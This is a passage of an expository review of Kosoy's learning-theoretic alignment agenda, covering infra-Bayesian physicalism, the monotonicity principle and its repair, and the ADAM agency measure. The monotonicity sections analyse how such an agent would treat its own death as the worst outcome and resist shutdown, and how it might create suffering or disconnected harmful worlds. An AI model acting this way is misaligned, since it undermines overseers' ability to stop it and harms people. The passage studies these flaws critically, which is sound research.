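Physicists have disagreed for about a century over what this implies about the world. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the quantum state "collapses" to match each result that someone observes. On the many-worlds interpretation, it never collapses, and every result occurs in some branch of the universe. Kosoy objects that the Copenhagen interpretation predicts only observations, which isn't enough for an agent that cares about things it doesn't observe. She also objects that many worlds doesn't explain why an agent should expect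 one branch more than another.

In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Szűcs models an agent with a memory tape in a quantum environment, and the combined system never collapses. A physical history lists the result of every measurement anyone could make on the system. The results of each measurement follow the Born rule, but the correlations between different measurements have Knightian uncertainty. The only unknown computation is the agent's policy. The bridge transform determines which sequences of observations some copy of the agent experiences.

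Szűcs first shows that the results don't match the Copenhagen interpretation exactly. Even with a single quantum bit, more than one copy of the agent can exist, each with a different observation. In this respect the theory resembles many worlds, although not every branch has to occur.

The theory does agree with the Copenhagen interpretation about events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. If an event has Copenhagen probability p, let u be the highest probability the theory allows for no copy of the agent experiencing it. Szűcs proves upper and lower limits on u, which work out as

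$$1-\sqrt{p\,(2-p)}\;\le\;u\;\le\;1-p$$

| Copenhagen probability of the event | Lower limit on u | Upper limit on u |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

This is enough to make statistical predictions. Over a long series of experiments, a total far from the Born rule's prediction has a tiny Copenhagen probability, so very probably no copy of the agent sees such a total.

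Another theorem shows that if the agent can always get from any state to any other, the best policies under the two interpretations have nearly the same average loss over a long enough time. This can fail when the first observation settles everything that follows, because the physicalist agent typically gives more weight to the better branches.

The interpretations differ more sharply in the thought experiment "Wigner's friend". A friend measures a particle in a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory from outside. In one version, Wigner can be certain of his result, but the friend expects it to be 50–50 if she believes her own measurement caused a collapse. Szűcs considers a friend who wants Wigner to get a particular result. A physicalist friend chooses the policy that works if no collapse happens, while a friend who believes in collapse chooses a different one.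 The article omits the detailed calculations for this example.

One reader replied that the Copenhagen interpretation is still consistent if people use it only to predict measurements, since Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened. This is a fair defence of the interpretation as a tool for physicists, but it doesn't answer Kosoy's objection about agents with other goals.

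The proofs of the theorems about probabilities and decisions are again in a forum post. Kosoy had not been sure that the approach would work, and calls the outcome a milestone. The result shows that the bridge transform can give sensible answers for a theory it was not designed for. But it hardly tests the idea that the agent is part of the world, because Szűcs's model still separates agent from environment and assumes that the policy affects physics. In a more realistic model, this link would come from a theory of how the agent arose in the universe, but nobody has formalised such a theory. Kosoy adds that someone needs to recheck the results for the newer version of infra-Bayesian physicalism.

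### What is still missing

The 2021 article ends with a long list of open questions. The table shows what has become of the main ones.

| Open in 2021 | Progress since then | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bounds | A proposed definition of learning, but no bounds | Informal idea |
| A natural simplicity prior | A suggested construction | Informal idea |
| Infinite sets of programs | A proposed mathematical structure for Γ | Informal idea |
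| Values defined by theories of physics that involve chance | No solution in the articles by Szűcs or Ogren | Informal idea |
| Agreement between agents about what the universe realises | No theorem in either article | Informal idea |
| Quantum mechanics | Szűcs's interpretation, in a simplified model | Theorem proved in a forum post |
| Alternatives to the monotonicity principle | Ogren's article presents a revised bridge transform | Theorem proved in a forum post |

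Kosoy told Filan about her idea for a simplicity prior. The Solomonoff prior uses ordinary programs, but hers would use programs that can also consult an "oracle" whose answers are unpredictable. The agent would have Knightian uncertainty about those answers. Her prior would presumably be uncomputable, like the Solomonoff prior, so it would not be the frugal prior that the agenda also needs.

A program counts as realised whenever an agent is certain of its output, which seems to make realisation a matter of opinion. If an AI and its user disagreed about which computations the universe runs, they could have the same loss function and still want different things. Kosoy and Appel suggest that agents might agree because they are part of the universe. Once an agent learns a fact, the universe contains that fact, and another agent that knows this should agree. They hoped to develop this into a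 theorem, which might also help against simulation attacks by ruling out hypotheses that the user would have no reason to believe.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest hole in IBP. Ogren also argues that the theory probably reflects something deep about agency, because it was designed to remove the agent's privileged position and turned out to help with several other problems, such as unobserved values and the agent's own existence. This is some evidence for the theory, but so far it has helped mostly by providing definitions. Without regret bounds, nobody knows whether an agent could learn enough to act well by these definitions.

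Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. Because of traps, the agent has to learn about computations, as her metacognitive agents do, rather than which physical hypothesis is true. In her design, a "Learner" runs programs on a "Simulator" and then writes a program for a "Controller", which deals with the outside world. The agent's average regret should approach zero as it gets more computing time. The definition also replaces the fair counterfactuals of 2021 with a new rule, but Kosoy hasn't proved that any agent can meet it.

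The new definition ignores the side effects of the programs the Learner runs, including any harm to people it simulates, because an agent that worried about them could not experiment freely. Kosoy thinks an attack from inside the computer is unlikely, since the Learner receives no outside observations while experimenting, and a harmful program would have little chance to discover how to break out.

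## Must a physicalist agent always prefer that more computations run?

An agent that cares about simulated people should want some simulations not to run, but the physicalist agents proposed in 2021 could not want this. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel show that a physicalist agent acts as if running more computations could never make things worse, although it may be indifferent. They call this the monotonicity principle and consider it the theory's most objectionable feature.

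### Where the principle comes from

The principle follows from the definition of the bridge transform, in which a smaller set α means the universe realises more facts about computations.

The transform's second test changes the programs' outputs and deletes the cases that then fall outside α, and the hypothesis must allow what is left. Suppose a distribution passes, and α then shrinks but still contains the actual outputs. The test deletes at least as many cases as before, so the remaining probabilities are the same or lower. A hypothesis that allows a distribution also allows every version of it with lower probabilities, so the new distribution passes too. The transform therefore never rules out that more programs are running.

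An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, so it has to consider all these smaller sets. Whatever loss function L its designers choose, its worst-case loss under a hypothesis is the same as if they had chosen

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha')$$

where y gives the actual outputs of all programs. This function never rises when the universe realises more. Both steps are theorems proved in forum posts.

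Suppose a program simulates a person, and the agent doesn't know the program's output. The agent can leave its computer off or run the program and display the result.

| Person simulated | Loss if the program runs | Loss if it doesn't | Worst case, computer off | Worst case, computer on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Suffering | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When the computer is off, the agent still can't rule out that the program is running somewhere out of sight. It therefore counts the suffering whether the computer is on or off, so the slightest benefit would make it switch the computer on.

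### Red rooms and green rooms

When a reader asked for an explanation without symbols, Kosoy described a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. R is the program that computes the agent's action after it sees red, and G is the same for green. The universe may run neither program, only R, only G, or both. The monotonicity principle then requires that

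$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(R)\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(G)\ge L(\text{both})$$

The agent can prefer either room to the other, by any amount, but it must rank running neither program worst and running both best. Suppose its designers try to give it a strong dislike of red rooms.

| Programs that run | Loss the designers chose | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 9 |
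| Only R | 9 | 9 |
| Only G | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The agent's dislike of red rooms has no effect. Adding R changes nothing, whether or not G is running, while adding G always helps.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself are never bad. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. The loss function they suggest for selfish agents counts only the best-off copy, so a copy in agony wouldn't matter as long as another was comfortable. They call this formula somewhat arbitrary, but any formula would have to obey the principle.

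For an agent that cares about the wider world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to it. Creating a separate world that never interacts with this one can't be bad, even if everyone in it suffers. These comparisons hold the outputs of all programs fixed, but Kosoy doesn't think dropping this condition changes the general conclusions.

Many people have preferences that conflict with this. Someone might choose a painless death over decades of torture, or think it wrong to create a world that contains only misery. About a year after the article appeared, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

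### Would the misalignment matter?

The first defence was that an AI with this flaw would rarely do much harm. Kosoy and Appel imagine an AI that has learned its user's loss function and acts on the version of it that obeys the principle. They expect it to go wrong in only two kinds of case. If its only options were the destruction of everything and a future even worse than that, it might choose the worse future, but something would already have gone terribly wrong by then. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, but it would usually have no reason to.

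They give an exception to the second point. An AI that serves several users might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world might contain atrocities against Bob. Their argument is informal, and they warn that they may have overlooked other ways for the AI to fail.

Matolcsi's *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) gives the example of an agent that can give a child an ice cream only by creating a new person and torturing them for a hundred years. The example doesn't require disconnected worlds or a choice between terrible futures. Matolcsi assumes that torturing many identical copies of someone isn't proportionally worse than torturing one. Physicalism goes further and doesn't count copies at all.

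Suppose the badness of torture grows as the square root of the number of copies tortured. The first copy adds 1. But an agent that assumes the worst about whatever it can't observe might suppose that a trillion copies are already suffering inside quarks, in which case one more would add only about 0.0000005. Ice creams are good, so the agent assumes there are no hidden ones, and the one in the deal keeps its full value. The agent therefore accepts the deal. A Bayesian would refuse, because it would have no reason to expect more hidden torture than hidden ice cream.

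Matolcsi concludes that the problem affects infra-Bayesianism in general, not only its physicalist version. Kosoy replies that it arises only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything to be simulated somewhere. The physicalist version makes this assumption because it gives the theory convenient mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. Kosoy conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but doesn't know whether they are necessary.

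Another commenter argued that an agent soon learns not to assume the worst. For example, it can see that the chair in its room isn't broken, so it has no reason to act as if it were. This is a good answer for things the agent can see, and it resembles Kosoy's answer about strokes, but it doesn't help with suffering that leaves no visible trace.

According to Matolcsi, Kosoy has also argued that an AI would create little suffering because the same resources could create happiness instead. Matolcsi strongly rejects this reasoning. It gives the AI a reason not to create suffering for its own sake. But if the least resource-intensive way to achieve something good also caused suffering, as in the ice cream example, the AI would consider only the resources used. Kosoy stressed that she wasn't proposing to build a powerful AI on her current philosophical assumptions.

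### Could people be the ones who are wrong?

Kosoy and Appel also considered whether the principle might be compatible with human preferences, or even correct. They thought the most plausible explanation for the apparent conflict was that people aren't perfect physicalists. Human ancestors had no need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating their own minds as a special part of the universe. A person may also need an additional theory about which of several copies they will experience being. One reader suggested that evolution gave people an intense aversion to certain kinds of suffering, which can outweigh their wish to exist in situations that evolution didn't prepare them for. These explanations may be right about people, but an AI that is supposed to adopt human values would still have no way to express some of them.

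Another possible explanation is that an agent can't be certain what death is like, because it has never died before. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it can rank death above the worst outcome. On this view, someone who prefers death to torture isn't fully convinced that death is the end. This is hard to accept of people who are confident that nothing follows death and would still choose it.

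Kosoy later suggested that the universe can run only a limited number of computations. If an agent values each happy life at 1 and each miserable life at 0, a miserable life then lowers the total value by 1 because it takes the place of a happy one. This explains why the agent would avoid misery when happiness is available, but not why someone would prefer an empty universe to a miserable one.

Her strangest suggestion was that people may be mistaken in thinking that hell is worse than death. If only a person's best-off future copy matters, a "dead copy" could always be the one that counts, and the people who seemed to be in hell would experience nothing. Kosoy and Appel also listed accepting the principle as an option, but considered it the least plausible. Looking back on the article, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

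### Removing the constraint

Kosoy later found a way to change the mathematics instead, and sketched it in a short forum post. In the original theory, a hypothesis about what the universe runs must remain unchanged when the bridge transform acts on it again, which forces the hypothesis to allow for extra computations. Kosoy replaced this condition with a weaker one, which roughly requires that if program P's output determines whether program Q runs, then P runs too, and that logically equivalent programs either all run or all don't.

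Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which contains full definitions and proofs, in April 2025. The article calls the original transform "liberal" and introduces a "conservative" one, which works as follows:

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the maximal distributions, those that no longer pass the test if any α is made larger. These are the ones in which the universe realises as little as the hypothesis permits.
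3. Change the programs' outputs in every possible way, delete the cases that fall outside α, and add the results.
4. Add all mixtures, limits and versions with lower probabilities, so that the result is again a set of the kind the theory uses.

The second step removes the monotonicity principle. In Kosoy's words, the new transform assumes that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis "contains a reason" why it must. For the program that simulates a suffering person, the worst-case losses become:

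| Transform | Computer off | Computer on |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 10 | 10 |
| Conservative | 0 | 10 |

The agent now has a reason to leave the computer off. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about all of them, or about the worst-off copy, instead of only the best-off one.

Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that satisfies the new condition, including hypotheses under which certain programs are definitely not running. Mixtures and intersections of such hypotheses also satisfy the condition. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats these properties as weak evidence that the new definition is natural.

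### What the repair costs

In the original theory, making a hypothesis more precise never added possibilities to the transform's result, but with the conservative transform it can. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a hypothesis allows every combination of outputs and physical facts. The program may or may not be running under the liberal transform, but it is definitely not running under the conservative one, so complete ignorance becomes certainty that computation and physics are unconnected. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 0, the program is definitely running under the conservative transform, a possibility that was previously excluded.

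The same thing can happen when an agent describes the physical world in more detail. If a hypothesis leaves out the screen that shows a program's output, the conservative transform treats the program as not running. If the screen is added, the transform treats the program as running.

Kosoy and Appel considered a very similar repair in 2021, which also kept only the maximal distributions. They called it a "cheap way" to escape the principle and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The newer version adds the third step so that the result satisfies the new condition, but this doesn't restore the lost property. Nobody yet knows whether the loss matters for learning, because there are no regret bounds for physicalist agents of either kind.

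The table shows what happens to the main theorems of the original theory.

| Property | With the conservative transform |
|---|---|
| Dropping α gives back the original hypothesis | Still true; it follows from the definitions |
| Applying the transform again adds nothing new | Still true; Ogren proves it |
| The limit on how probable it is that a program isn't running, based on overlap | Still true, because the maximal distributions reach the same limit |
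| A more precise hypothesis never adds possibilities | False; Ogren gives a counterexample |
| A more detailed description of physics never adds possibilities | False, as the screen example shows |
| A small change in the hypothesis makes only a small change in the result | No proof in Ogren's article |
| The theory agrees with ordinary infra-Bayesianism when agent and environment are separate | No proof in Ogren's article |

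The repair has had little independent scrutiny. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, credits her with all the mathematics and thanks one other person, Cole Wyeth, for reading a draft. Matolcsi's criticism came two years earlier, so it doesn't address the new definitions.

The repair answers part of that criticism, since the agent no longer has to assume hidden suffering under every hypothesis. But Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but never confidently learn that one is not, because a hidden copy might leave no trace. Its choices therefore still depend on its prior. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the suffering program runs only if the agent runs it, and under the second, the program might already be running somewhere. With the computer off, the loss is 0 under the first hypothesis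 and 10 under the second, for an average of 5. Switching the computer on raises the average to 10, so the agent counts only half of the harm. If the two hypotheses predict the same observations, no evidence will change that.

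## How does the agenda define agency and infer what an agent values?

Someone has to specify what goals an AI should have. Kosoy hopes that an AI could infer them from its user's behaviour. That requires solving the last of her five problems, descriptive agent theory, which is about recognising agents and their goals.

The difficulty is that a goal can easily be invented for anything. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes an argument by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to the exact history in which a rock lies still and 0 to every other history. The rock then maximises this function. The review mentions objections to Shah's conclusions, including one from Kosoy, but reports finding none to this point.

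### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

Here K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and V is the expected reward of the policy π in that environment. AIXI has the highest possible score. The measure lets us compare other agents with AIXI, but it has two major defects.

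The first is that scores depend heavily on the programming language that defines complexity. Suppose one world rewards only pulling the left lever and another rewards only pulling the right. If their descriptions are 10 and 13 bits long, respectively, an agent that always pulls left scores eight times as much as one that always pulls right. Another language could swap the lengths and reverse the ranking. In an extreme case, a language could produce a dogmatic prior under which a foolish policy is optimal.

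The second defect is the measure's fixed reward. An agent that is very good at making paperclips would score badly if the reward were for something else. A forum post, *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, suggests a rough definition that avoids choosing a reward. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve things that would help with almost any goal, such as harnessing the energy of stars. But someone who skilfully pursued a quiet life would still score poorly, and the score alone would not reveal what they wanted.

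### Counting the bits that serve a goal

Kosoy's own candidate is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* tentatively defines as

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\Big)$$

Here U is a computable utility function, and M is a universal computer, which determines a Solomonoff prior ζ<sub>M</sub>. Each pair of U and M is a possible interpretation of the policy, as an agent with that goal and those initial beliefs. The score of an interpretation has two parts:

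1. Among all policies that serve the goal at least as well as π does, judged by those beliefs, find the simplest. Its complexity in bits measures how hard it is to match π's performance.
2. Subtract K(U, M), the number of bits it takes to describe the goal and the beliefs. This is the penalty for a contrived interpretation.

The policy's ADAM score is that of its best interpretation.

Suppose the shortest description of a chess program is 60,000 bits long, any policy that wins as often takes at least 50,000 bits to describe, and the rules and the aim of winning take 5,000 bits. A table of arbitrary moves also takes 60,000 bits to describe, but it plays so badly that a 100-bit program does as well.

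| Policy | Supposed goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Length of the interpretation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Win | 50,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| Chess program | Do exactly what this program does | 60,000 | About 60,000 | About 0 |
| Table of moves | Win | 100 | 5,000 | −4,900 |
| Table of moves | Do exactly what this table does | 60,000 | About 60,000 | About 0 |

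The chess program therefore scores at least 45,000. Kosoy suggests thinking of the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

The goal "do exactly what this policy does" scores about zero because its description has to contain the policy. This makes it about as long as the policy's own description, so the two terms cancel. The terms also cancel for a dogmatic prior under which any departure from the policy leads to disaster, because that prior has to specify the policy too.

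Kosoy lists four properties of ADAM:

- AIXI has an infinite score. This requires a goal that no computable policy serves equally well.
- A computable policy's score is at most about its own complexity.
- Computable policies can have arbitrarily high scores, with nearly all of their bits contributing.
- Changing the language that defines complexity changes scores by at most a constant.

She calls these properties easy to check and doesn't write out the proofs, so they barely count as theorems proved in a forum post. The second holds because every policy does at least as well as itself, so the first term can't exceed the policy's complexity.

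The proof of the third property uses a goal for which computable policies can come as close as desired to the best performance without reaching it. Among the policies that meet a threshold just below the best performance, the simplest has a score of at least its own complexity minus the fixed complexity of describing the goal and beliefs, because no simpler policy does as well. As the threshold rises toward the best performance, this policy's complexity grows without limit, because there are only finitely many policies below any given complexity and none of them is optimal.

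ADAM covers only goals that a computer can evaluate to any required accuracy from a long enough finite history. This excludes "Never let the light turn red", because however long the light has stayed green, it could still turn red later. A version that gives later red lights less and less weight would qualify.

### Powerful agents can have short programs

The chess example assumed that no short program plays well, which is false if running time doesn't matter. A program that searches every possible continuation of the game needs little more than the rules. If the search adds 1,000 bits, the whole program is 6,000 bits long and could play at least as well as any human. Even a grandmaster would then score at most 1,000 under the interpretation "wants to win".

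One commenter on the 2023 article raised a general version of this objection. A program can approximate AIXI, and the approximation improves as one number in the program increases. That number can be extremely large and still have a short description. The resulting agent would pursue its goal very well, but its ADAM score would be low because its program is short.

Kosoy replied that she was well aware of the problem and considered this version of ADAM a toy model. A realistic version would take computing time into account and should ultimately be based on a frugal universal prior. The penalty for long computations would have to be steep. One standard measure of complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, so a search through 10<sup>120</sup> chess games would add only about 400 bits.

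Several questions are open even for the toy model.

| Question | Status |
|---|---|
| If a program uses coin tosses to create a policy, is the policy's expected score at most about the program's complexity? | Stated conjecture that it is |
| How large are the gaps between possible scores? | Open problem |
| How high can the score be for a policy with n internal states? | At most the order of n log n; whether scores of order n occur for arbitrarily large n is open |
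| Does it matter if the first term uses the chance that a random policy does as well, instead of the simplest such policy? | The alternative score is never much higher than ADAM; whether it can be much lower is open |

The conjecture about coin tosses expresses the idea that it is hard to create an agent by accident. A short program can fill a table with a million random moves, which gives the policy a complexity of about a million bits. If the conjecture is right, we should expect almost none of those bits to contribute to agency.

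### Does an ideal agent's behaviour determine its goal?

Kosoy proposes inferring what an agent wants by finding the utility functions that give its policy the highest score, or close to it. She starts with the simpler case in which the agent's prior is known, because beliefs and desires can be hard to separate. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance of rain and would pay $90 to avoid getting wet. Another thinks there is a 90% chance and would pay $10. Each is willing to pay $9 for an umbrella. The amount each would pay once it starts raining could distinguish them, but not if money might be worth more to them on rainy days than on dry ones. When neither the prior nor the utility function is known, Kosoy suggests inferring only their product.

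With a known prior, she conjectured that the behaviour of an ideal agent nearly determines its utility function. More precisely, if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions u and v, then the functions are "locally equivalent". This means that for every infinite history x, there are numbers α > 0 and β such that

$$u(y)=\alpha\,v(y)+\beta$$

for every history y that agrees with x for long enough. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes an agent's choices, so no theorem could rule that out. Kosoy allowed α and β to vary between histories because small changes to a few rewards might not affect the best policy.

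A reader asked whether changing the utility of a strange Go position from −1 to −1.01 would matter to a player who never reaches it. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". Suppose an agent's first action is to go left or right, and left is clearly better. A second utility function could agree with the first after "left" and give 0 to everything after "right". The agent would go left and then act the same way under both functions. But if the first function distinguishes between outcomes on the right, the two aren't locally equivalent there.

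She suggested four possible repairs.

| Repair | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Let utility depend only on observations, not on actions | A second counterexample defeats it, at least for very simple policies |
| Use "instrumental" reward functions, which depend on what the agent could still observe | No proof yet |
| Compare the utility functions only on histories that the policy can produce | The result may be too weak for the agenda's alignment protocol |
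| Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take | It is unclear how to extend this to imperfect agents |

The second counterexample came from another reader. In a version of it, an agent can press a green button or a red button, and thinks that a lamp will probably flash the colour it presses. Two utility functions, 1 − 2<sup>−k</sup> and 1 − 3<sup>−k</sup>, depend on the number k of green flashes before the first red one. Always pressing green is best for both, and both equal 1 if the lamp never flashes red. If it does flash red, the first function is 2<sup>−k</sup> below 1 and the second is 3<sup>−k</sup> below 1. The ratio between these shortfalls grows without limit as k increases, so no fixed α can relate the two functions.

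This example is less damaging than it looks because a policy of always pressing green is so simple that its ADAM score is close to zero, and Kosoy never expected the goals of such systems to be well defined. She also thinks there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock. The reader suspected that the problem would persist for agents with an infinite score, but couldn't find a concrete example.

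Even a correct uniqueness theorem would apply only to perfect agents. To learn what people want, an AI would need a result about agents with high but finite scores, showing that their inferred goals don't depend much on the choice of programming language. Kosoy expects something like this to be true, but the idea is still informal.

### Can anyone infer values from behaviour?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Someone who always orders tea might like tea and be good at getting what they like. They might also hate tea and always choose the worst option, or have no preferences and follow a rule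 to order tea.

All three explanations would fit perfectly even if an observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation. The choice between them still matters, because an AI that adopted the second would try to deprive the person of tea.

Preferring simple explanations is not enough to infer a person's values from their behaviour. An explanation that says the person has no preferences and just follows a rule needs almost nothing beyond a full description of the behaviour. It also takes only a few extra bits to change an explanation in which someone pursues a goal well into one in which they want the opposite and pursue it badly. The true explanation has to specify both the person's real values and their real biases, so it may well be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and can't get these from behaviour.

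Kosoy argues the opposite, on the basis of ADAM. Her measure favours a goal that has a short description and that the agent serves so well that it is hard to match, rather than the shortest complete explanation of the agent's behaviour. "No preferences" gains nothing on the second criterion, because every policy serves an empty goal equally well. "Hates tea and always chooses the worst option" is not a candidate, because ADAM treats every policy as an attempt to do well.

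This answers the examples because ADAM assumes that an agent's goal is whatever it is unusually good at achieving. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assumption of this kind is necessary, so their theorem is compatible with the proposal. The disagreement is about whether this assumption gives the right answer for people.

Consider a smoker who wants to quit. The smoker's behaviour might fit two goals, with these illustrative numbers:

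| Supposed goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Length of the interpretation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy | 6,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Stay healthy and smoke | 6,400 | 600 | 5,800 |

ADAM would favour the second goal, because mentioning cigarettes adds only 100 bits to its description and accounts for 400 bits of skill at obtaining them. A systematic weakness can look like a value if it is easy to describe. A version of ADAM that allowed for the limits and noise Kosoy blames for irrational habits might treat smoking as a mistake, but the present formula cannot represent a craving that the person would rather not have.

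*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes a more practical approach. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two ways of predicting an agent's decisions. The first is to assume that the agent chooses, with some degree of reliability, whatever serves a given goal, and the second is to guess at random. The more the first improves on the second, the more goal-directed the agent is.

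For example, suppose an agent chooses between two levers ten times, and one of the levers serves the goal. If the agent always pulls that lever, the goal predicts each choice with certainty instead of with probability one half, so the score is 10 bits. If it pulls that lever 75% of the time, the score is about 1.9 bits, and if it chooses by tossing a coin, the score is zero.

Unlike ADAM, this measure has algorithms that can compute it, and MacDermott and colleagues have run them on Markov decision processes. It also works when the goal is unknown, by searching a set of possible utility functions, but the researchers have to choose the set. If the set included the goal "do exactly what this policy does" for every policy, every deterministic policy would get the highest score. ADAM's penalty for complicated goals is meant to make choosing a set unnecessary.

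### Measuring a physicalist agent

ADAM inherits AIXI's boundary between agent and environment. In their 2021 article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy and Appel define a separate measure for agents without this boundary. In simplified notation, the intelligence of a program G is

$$g(G)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L_{\mathrm{pol}}(\pi,\zeta)\le L_{\mathrm{pol}}(G^*,\zeta)\big]$$

where G* is the policy that the program actually follows, L<sub>pol</sub> is the worst-case loss of a policy, ζ is the prior, and ξ is a baseline distribution from which to draw random policies. If a random policy has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing at least as well as the program, the program's intelligence is 10 bits.

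An agent's score depends on the baseline distribution of random policies. Suppose an agent makes ten yes-or-no decisions correctly, and any mistake would increase its loss. If the random policies toss a coin for each decision, the agent scores 10 bits. But if the right answer is always "yes" and the baseline favours simple policies, "always yes" might have a probability of 1 in 4, so the agent would score only 2 bits. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simplicity.

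With such a baseline, no program can have infinite intelligence, because there is always some chance of drawing the policy it follows. The measure doesn't apply to an uncomputable agent like AIXI, which has no program. A program could be given unlimited extra information, but that information would have to include the program's best policy, which may depend on its own code, and it isn't obvious that this circular problem has a solution. The physicalist theory therefore has no obvious equivalent of AIXI, and Kosoy considers an ideal agent a less natural concept there.

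Kosoy and Appel expect that finite scores can be arbitrarily high, since a program could obtain its own code by quining and search through all policies until it found a nearly optimal one. Their definition is precise but covers only a limited time, and the claim is still a conjecture because they leave a proof for the unlimited case to future work. The measure also takes the loss function as given, so it can't identify an agent's values without something like ADAM.

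### Caring about things nobody observes

ADAM's utility functions depend only on the agent's actions and observations, but people care about things they never see. Suppose someone wants fewer people to suffer from malaria. The obvious workaround is to replace the true utility U with the best estimate that the available evidence d allows:

$$U'(d)=\mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid d]$$

Here x is the true state of the world, including the number of people with malaria. The expectation depends on the agent's prior, so any error in its initial beliefs becomes part of what it wants. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty, there may be no single expectation to use.

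Kosoy's main alternative within the ordinary framework is "hidden rewards". The designers first choose an ontology, a partial model of the world that contains the things the agent cares about. For example, the states could be numbers of malaria cases, and the model would specify what the agent might observe in each state. It would use credal sets to leave the rest unspecified, such as how the weather affects mosquitoes. The agent's hypotheses can be much more detailed than the ontology, but each needs a translation from its own states to the ontology's states. The reward depends on the translated state, even if the agent never observes that state.

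Hidden rewards make learning harder, even in a world without traps. Suppose a clinic can prescribe one of two drugs and never finds out whether its patients recover. It can't learn which drug is better, so its regret may grow in proportion to the number of patients. If the clinic can buy a blood test that reveals the result, it can learn which drug is better. The theory of "partial monitoring" classifies problems like these when actions have no lasting effects. With a finite number of actions and outcomes, the lowest achievable regret over n rounds is zero or grows as √n, n<sup>2/3</sup> or n. The clinic with the blood test is in the n<sup>2/3</sup> class. Kosoy wants to extend this theory to worlds where actions have lasting effects.

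An ontology can also restrict what the agent expects to see. If the ontology assumes that every malaria case appears in a hospital report within a week, the agent can't make sense of a world where the reports stop. Kosoy sees no reason why the real world should satisfy an assumption that comes only from an agent's values. She therefore wants "undogmatic" ontologies, which are compatible with every possible pattern of observations. It is hard to find one in which the agent can also learn and the reward doesn't reduce to something the agent can observe. Kosoy at first didn't know whether an undogmatic ontology with these properties could have finitely many states, but later found a way to construct many examples, some of them finite. Szűcs has continued this work.

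Instrumental reward functions avoid the need for an ontology. The reward depends on the "instrumental state", which specifies what the agent would observe in the future for each way it might act. For example, an agent could value having food in a closed fridge, because the food affects what it would see if it opened the door. But it couldn't distinguish two situations that would look the same whatever it did, so it couldn't care about people on a distant planet whose lives will never affect anything it might observe.

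Kosoy has proved in a forum post that agents can learn with instrumental reward functions, but there is no simple, natural way to write down a particular goal in this form. Hidden rewards are easier to specify but harder to learn. She would like to know which hidden rewards have an instrumental equivalent, possibly one that also depends on the agent's history, but this is an open problem.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism gives another answer, since its agents value computations instead of observations. In the malaria example, the designers would write a program that calculates how the number of cases changes from week to week, given the agent's actions and outside influences. A history of the epidemic would count as real if the universe ran this program at every step and obtained the states in that history. The agent would then evaluate the best real history, assuming the worst about anything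 the universe doesn't compute.

Kosoy and Appel treat the Game of Life similarly, so a region of the grid counts only if the universe also computes all the earlier cells that determined it. These definitions are precise, but they appear in a forum post, and the original version is subject to the monotonicity principle. Kosoy thinks hidden rewards may translate naturally into this framework, so designers might not have to choose between the two approaches. The definitions don't yet cover chance, which a realistic model of malaria would involve.

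## What alignment protocol does the agenda propose, and what does it rest on?

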